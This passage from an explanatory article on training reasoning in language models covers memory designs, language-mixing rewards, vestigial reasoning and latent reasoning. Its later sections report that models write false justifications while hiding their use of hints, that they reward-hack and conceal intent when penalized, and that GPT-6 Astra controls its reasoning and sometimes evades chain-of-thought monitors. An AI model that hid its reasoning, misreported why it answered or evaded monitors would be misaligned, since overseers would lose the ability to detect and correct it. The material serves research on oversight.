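| Ordinary training, with rounds | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
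| Reasoning Cache training, with rounds | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

On HMMT, adding the rounds raised the original model's score by 17 points without any training. Reasoning Cache training added almost ten more, but ordinary training followed by rounds achieved 3.5 of those. On FrontierScience, Reasoning Cache training gained only 0.6 points more than ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the rounds, and training makes the model better at using them.

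With 32 rounds, or 512,000 tokens, the HMMT score reached nearly 70%. This was less than four points higher than with 12 rounds, but took more than two and a half times as many tokens.

#### Could the tokens have gone to more attempts?

A developer could spend 192,000 tokens on 12 separate attempts instead of 12 connected rounds. To test whether connected rounds can solve problems that separate attempts can't, Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. They gave each problem 16 runs of up to 256,000 tokens. With rounds, the original model solved about 20% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

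Sixteen runs of that length allow as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000 tokens each, so the comparison is reasonable. It slightly favors the rounds, because the researchers selected problems on which separate attempts had already failed. Another 256 attempts would have solved a few of these by luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of this size.

### How much structure should the memory have?

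Both designs limit what the model carries forward, but they differ in how much they shape it. Wu and colleagues tested a less structured memory by giving the model the full text of the previous attempt in each round and asking it to refine that text. After similar training, this version scored 61.3 on HMMT and 60.4 on the AIME, compared with 66.3 and 74.9 for summaries. The two were almost equal on FrontierScience.

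The summary doesn't need much prescribed content, though. In tests without training, a summary that contained only the answer did poorly. Scores rose as the summary grew and were best at two paragraphs or more, but passing on the full text instead lowered them again. The useful constraint seems to be that the model must discard most of its text. Delethink's success with raw text fits this, since its resets also discard most of the reasoning.

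Each round has to be long enough for the model to make progress worth summarizing. The untrained model did as well with 8,000 tokens of reasoning per round as with 16,000. With 4,000, nearly half of its attempts ended unfinished and its performance dropped, because the summaries recorded so little progress that the model tended to start again.

AgenticRag-R1's stack is the most structured memory of the three. Jiang and colleagues compared it with Mem1, which trains an agent to maintain one compact internal state. With the 3B model, the stack scored 33.6% and Mem1 scored 15.0%. But the untrained 3B model scored 18.3% without searching, so Mem1 had evidently failed to learn in this setup, and the result is a poor guide to how a well-trained free-form memory would compare with a stack.

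### Does a fixed workspace escape the Bitter Lesson?

Sutton objects to building in people's ideas about how thinking works, as Ctrl-R does with its list of phrases and AgenticRag-R1 with its six actions. The objection applies less to Ctrl-R, because the model can learn from the reward to drop a pattern that doesn't help, and the steering stops after training. Still, the model gets help only with the patterns that someone thought to list.

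Delethink largely escapes Sutton's objection to building human ideas about reasoning into a model. People choose the size of the chunks, but the reward shapes what the model writes in them, including the text it carries over. As hardware improves, developers can enlarge the chunks without a new theory of reasoning. The model's answers also improve with more computation, at least at test time, which is what Sutton asks of a general method.

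Reasoning Cache leaves less to learning, because people wrote the instruction to summarize, and training treats the summaries as inputs without rewarding them directly. The way the model summarizes can therefore improve only as a side effect of better reasoning. Rewarding a summary for the success of the rounds that follow it would leave more to learning, but would bring back the problem of assigning credit across a very long attempt.

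Both designs build in the human assumption that a short record is enough to continue from, and the large crosswords show that this isn't always true. A model can learn to use a small workspace well, but even with more training it can't read text that the system has deleted. The assumption could also become unnecessary. Its main advantage is that attention needs less compute, and this advantage would shrink with architectures whose compute grows more slowly with length. However, Aghajohari and colleagues expect such architectures to suit reasoning for the same reason that Delethink works.

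These experiments used too little computation to test the Bitter Lesson. The trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the runs that tested the designs lasted from 150 to 1,000 steps. Aghajohari and colleagues tried larger models only without training, because training them would have required more computation than they had available. Their results with gpt-oss-120b make it likely that a large model could start learning under Delethink. It is still unknown whether that model would end up performing better than one that used the same amount of computation and had access to all of its own reasoning.

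## Must the reasoning stay readable?

When a model writes a summary for its own next round, nobody else has to understand it. The same is true of any reasoning under an outcome reward, which is given for a right answer however hard the reasoning is for a person to follow. For the apple problem, the note "3, +6" would get the same reward as two full sentences.

Reasoning starts out readable because the base model learned from text that people wrote for other people. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model helps keep it readable, but less so when the reference copy is itself updated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's developers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, using 26 copies over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift without tying the model to its original way of writing.

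### Mixing languages

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the mixing to the base model's training data, which covered several languages but mainly those two. An outcome reward does not penalize switching languages. Switching could even help, for example if the model learned a method mostly from Chinese textbooks.

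Equations and code look the same in English and Chinese, so *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) ignores them and counts a switch at the first ordinary word in the other language. A chain that goes from English to Chinese and back contains two switches. The study gives Alibaba's QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1 models each problem in both languages. It also measures how long a model stays in the language that the prompt did not use, since a switch counts the same whether it lasts for one word or a whole page.

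For R1, DeepSeek's researchers discouraged mixing with a language reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. The researchers added this to the rest of the reward, but correctness still counts for more. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct attempt with only 60% of its words in the target language earns 1.6, while a wrong attempt entirely in that language earns 1.

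The language reward has more influence on questions the model always gets right. Suppose four attempts are all correct:

| Words in the target language | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.8 | −1.41 |

All four advantages would be zero without the language reward. When it is included, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns a small difference in wording into a full-strength update. Arora and Zanette had the same problem when they combined this division with a length penalty.

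DeepSeek's researchers tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly. They kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read. That seems reasonable for a product, though a test on one small model is weak evidence of how the reward would affect a large one. The reward measures only vocabulary, so a chain written entirely in English can receive the maximum reward and still make no sense.

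#### Does mixing help?

The slight loss in coding could mean that mixing languages had helped, or only that the extra reward competed with correctness. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) first collected about 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models in 18 languages to find kinds of language switching that might help. They then tried six ways of changing how models switch, using three models and seven languages, and analysed more than 80,000 further pieces of reasoning.

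Correct answers were more common when English dominated the reasoning, when switches between languages preserved the meaning, and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Very frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. The findings about English and even mixing seem to conflict, so they don't establish one ideal mixture. All of these findings are also correlations, and a model may switch frequently because it is already struggling, in which case forbidding the switches would not correct its answer.

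Still, the results suggest that a blanket rule against switching languages is crude. R1's reward penalizes accurate and confused switches alike, but a developer who cared only about scores would discourage just the confused ones.

### Text left over from training

Some reasoning is readable but no longer helps the model reach its answer. Researchers call it vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function through evolution. It can arise because an outcome reward reinforces any text that accompanies success, even text that did not contribute to it.

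Suppose a model learns to approve or reject loan applications, and the hidden rule is to approve everyone from Canada. Early in training, 20 of 100 attempts mention the applicant's country, and 80% of those reach the right decision. The other 80 attempts are right half the time. If a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.56. Attempts that mention the country average 0.24 above that, and the rest average 0.06 below. Training therefore makes the model mention the country more often, along with any stock phrases that happen to surround the mention.

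Meanwhile, the network may learn to connect the country with the decision directly, which takes very little computation. Attempts then succeed whether or not they mention the country, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer affects how often the model writes "the applicant is Canadian". The model keeps writing the sentence about as often as it did when the advantages reached zero, although deleting it would no longer change the decision.

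Hanna and Corrado's theory seems to predict otherwise because it assumes that the agent discounts later rewards. Each thought delays the reward and so slightly reduces its value, and the agent drops a thought once it can act as well without it. Reinforcement learning for language models usually has no such discount, and if there is no length penalty either, a useless sentence doesn't reduce the model's reward.

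Researchers can detect vestigial reasoning by removing it and checking whether the answers change. Accuracy dropped sharply when He and colleagues erased whole chains, which shows that the models relied on their reasoning but not that they needed every sentence of it. A finer test would delete one passage at a time and let the model continue, but the gap itself might cause errors even if the passage had been useless.

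A length penalty would remove much of this leftover text. But it would also reward the model for packing more meaning into fewer words, which could make the useful parts harder to read.

### Readable text that omits the real reason

A person can follow every sentence of a model's reasoning and still not learn why it gave its answer. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

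The researchers also rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning that they had used the hints. This is consistent with training on an outcome reward, which gives honest and invented reasoning the same score if they end in the same answer.

However, a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in work that Exame also describes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore show that the reasoning is incomplete, but not that it is unrelated to the answer.

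### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning frees a model most completely from human language, because the model carries its intermediate computation forward as internal vectors. When a model writes a token instead, its last layer produces a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The model converts this vector into probabilities, picks one token and starts its next pass from that token. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the vector could hold. Later passes can access earlier vectors through attention, but each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the top layer's result reaches the bottom of the next pass only through the chosen token.

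Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, removes this bottleneck:

1. The model reads the question as usual.
2. A marker switches it to latent mode.
3. The vector from the last layer becomes the next input directly, in place of a token.
4. This repeats for a set number of passes.
5. A second marker switches the model back to words, and it writes the answer.

Each extra pass adds sequential computation, as a written step does. A vector can also represent several possible next steps at once, while a written word tends to commit the model to one.

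Coconut's developers first train the model on written solutions, then replace the written steps with vectors a few at a time. In the original experiments with GPT-2, a very small model, Coconut beat written reasoning on a logic task that required searching among many paths, but did worse on school maths problems. The logic result gives some support to Silver and Sutton's view that human language is not the best medium for computation, though only for one kind of task and a model of that size.

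Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to latent reasoning. Coconut's latent steps involve no random choice, so they would be the same in every attempt in a GRPO group unless developers added randomness.

A model without a special design can also learn to do more of its thinking out of sight, within each ordinary pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models answer better without written reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and leave no room to write out the steps elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length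 of task such a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

The news site Forkast attributes Astra's less readable reasoning to recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. That claim is second-hand, and OpenAI mostly blames shorter and less informative reasoning.

### Why some developers don't grade the content

Readable reasoning lets people inspect a model, which gives developers a reason beyond scores to care whether it reasons in English, in mixed languages or in vectors. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when a model thinks in human language, people can check its reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They call this opportunity fragile, admit that such monitoring misses some misbehavior, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect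 monitorability.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a practical reason to keep reasoning readable. A person can't realistically check 10,000 lines of complicated code for a trick that earns an undeserved reward. But the model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second model could flag it. OpenAI also found that penalizing unwanted thoughts left most of the misbehavior in place and could lead a model to hide its intent. It therefore advises developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

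OpenAI's argument for minimal intervention does not depend on the Bitter Lesson. Sutton is concerned that human designs will hold a model back, whereas OpenAI is concerned that training a model to have acceptable-looking thoughts will give people less information about what it is going to do.

Reasoning left unconstrained may contain material that users should not see. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean the reasoning before users read it. The developer can then control what users see without training the reasoning model to write differently.

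For R1, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score R1's reasoning as well as its final summary. This discouraged harmful content wherever it appeared, but it also put direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek used such rewards only near the end of training, which limited that pressure. Its language reward also graded the reasoning, but it is less of a concern here because it depends on which language the words belong to, so it does not penalize a bad plan written in the target language.

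#### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI aims to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has not always managed to. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines incidents in the training of recent OpenAI models in which automated graders read the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript, so the reasoning could influence the reward. OpenAI's investigation made it less worried about these incidents, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative, and it has kept its policy of avoiding such grading.

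OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's reasoning came under no significant direct pressure from being graded. Certainty would be difficult because a large training run uses many graders, and a single one that receives the full transcript by mistake breaks the rule against grading the reasoning.

Developers may also have to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues asked them to evaluate this and publish the results. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to report it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company checks monitorability during training and before deployment.

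The checks matter because OpenAI relies on monitoring to argue that a model is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If such documentation depends on the reasoning to reveal bad intentions, it becomes weaker as the reasoning reveals less.

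### Less readable without any grading

Hiding the reasoning from graders has not been enough to preserve what it reveals. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure this, OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, read the first model's reasoning, actions or both and say what the first model did. The score is roughly the share of misbehavior the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent attempts it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score about 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero.

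When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and were sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed for longer chains, except in two tests. In one of these, a change the researchers had made to the situation influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

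Astra can also control its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI tests this by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. People have less reason to trust the text if the model can shape it freely. In tests that asked the model to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI found no sign that it could use unrelated text to conceal reasoning that a task required. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this kind of monitoring better in some tests.

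The rise in control puzzled OpenAI because, for Astra, it happened especially during reinforcement learning. The company was still investigating the cause. It was quite confident that architecture changes were not specifically responsible, and it noticed that control rose along with the model's ability to answer without reasoning.

OpenAI's broader study in November looked for causes across several generations of models. Both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and better base models need less written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

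That forecast rests on two indirect measures, which the researchers call imperfect. According to the Russian business publication Инк, models with more control over their reasoning did not always do better at avoiding monitors. Инк also reports that replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length makes monitoring easier. The smaller model can sometimes match the larger one's results, but it needs more computation and takes longer to answer.

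#### When more reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor that sees a model's full reasoning does not always catch more violations. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But the UK's AI Security Institute later found the opposite in a simulation where GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

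Exame points out that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result. A convincing justification may have led the monitor to miss an action it would otherwise have flagged. The two models also come from the same family and may share blind spots. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to check the actions separately, so that a plausible justification in the reasoning cannot affect how they are judged.

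### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If useful reasoning can fade without any grading, developers may want to train for readability after all. The difficulty is to do so without teaching the model to please a judge. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which *RAGEN-2* used to check whether reasoning depended on the question. Here it captures how closely the output depends on the reasoning:

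$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

where $Z$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose a model agrees to half of a set of borderline requests and refuses the other half. Before reading the reasoning, an observer faces one bit of uncertainty about what the model will do. If the reasoning makes the decision clear, it provides that whole bit. If the same general remarks about being careful come before both kinds of decision, it provides nothing.

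The method needs no labels, known right answer or monitor, so a model can earn the reward for reasoning that openly leads to a bad action. Someone inspecting the model would want to see such reasoning.

The method improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

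The formula does not require reasoning that people can read, since a private code could carry just as much information about the output. Monitoring improved in these experiments, which suggests that the models did not develop such a code. A harder case is a model like Astra, which may write less because it no longer needs the steps. Rewarding such a model for informative text could teach it to state its decision clearly without revealing how it decided.
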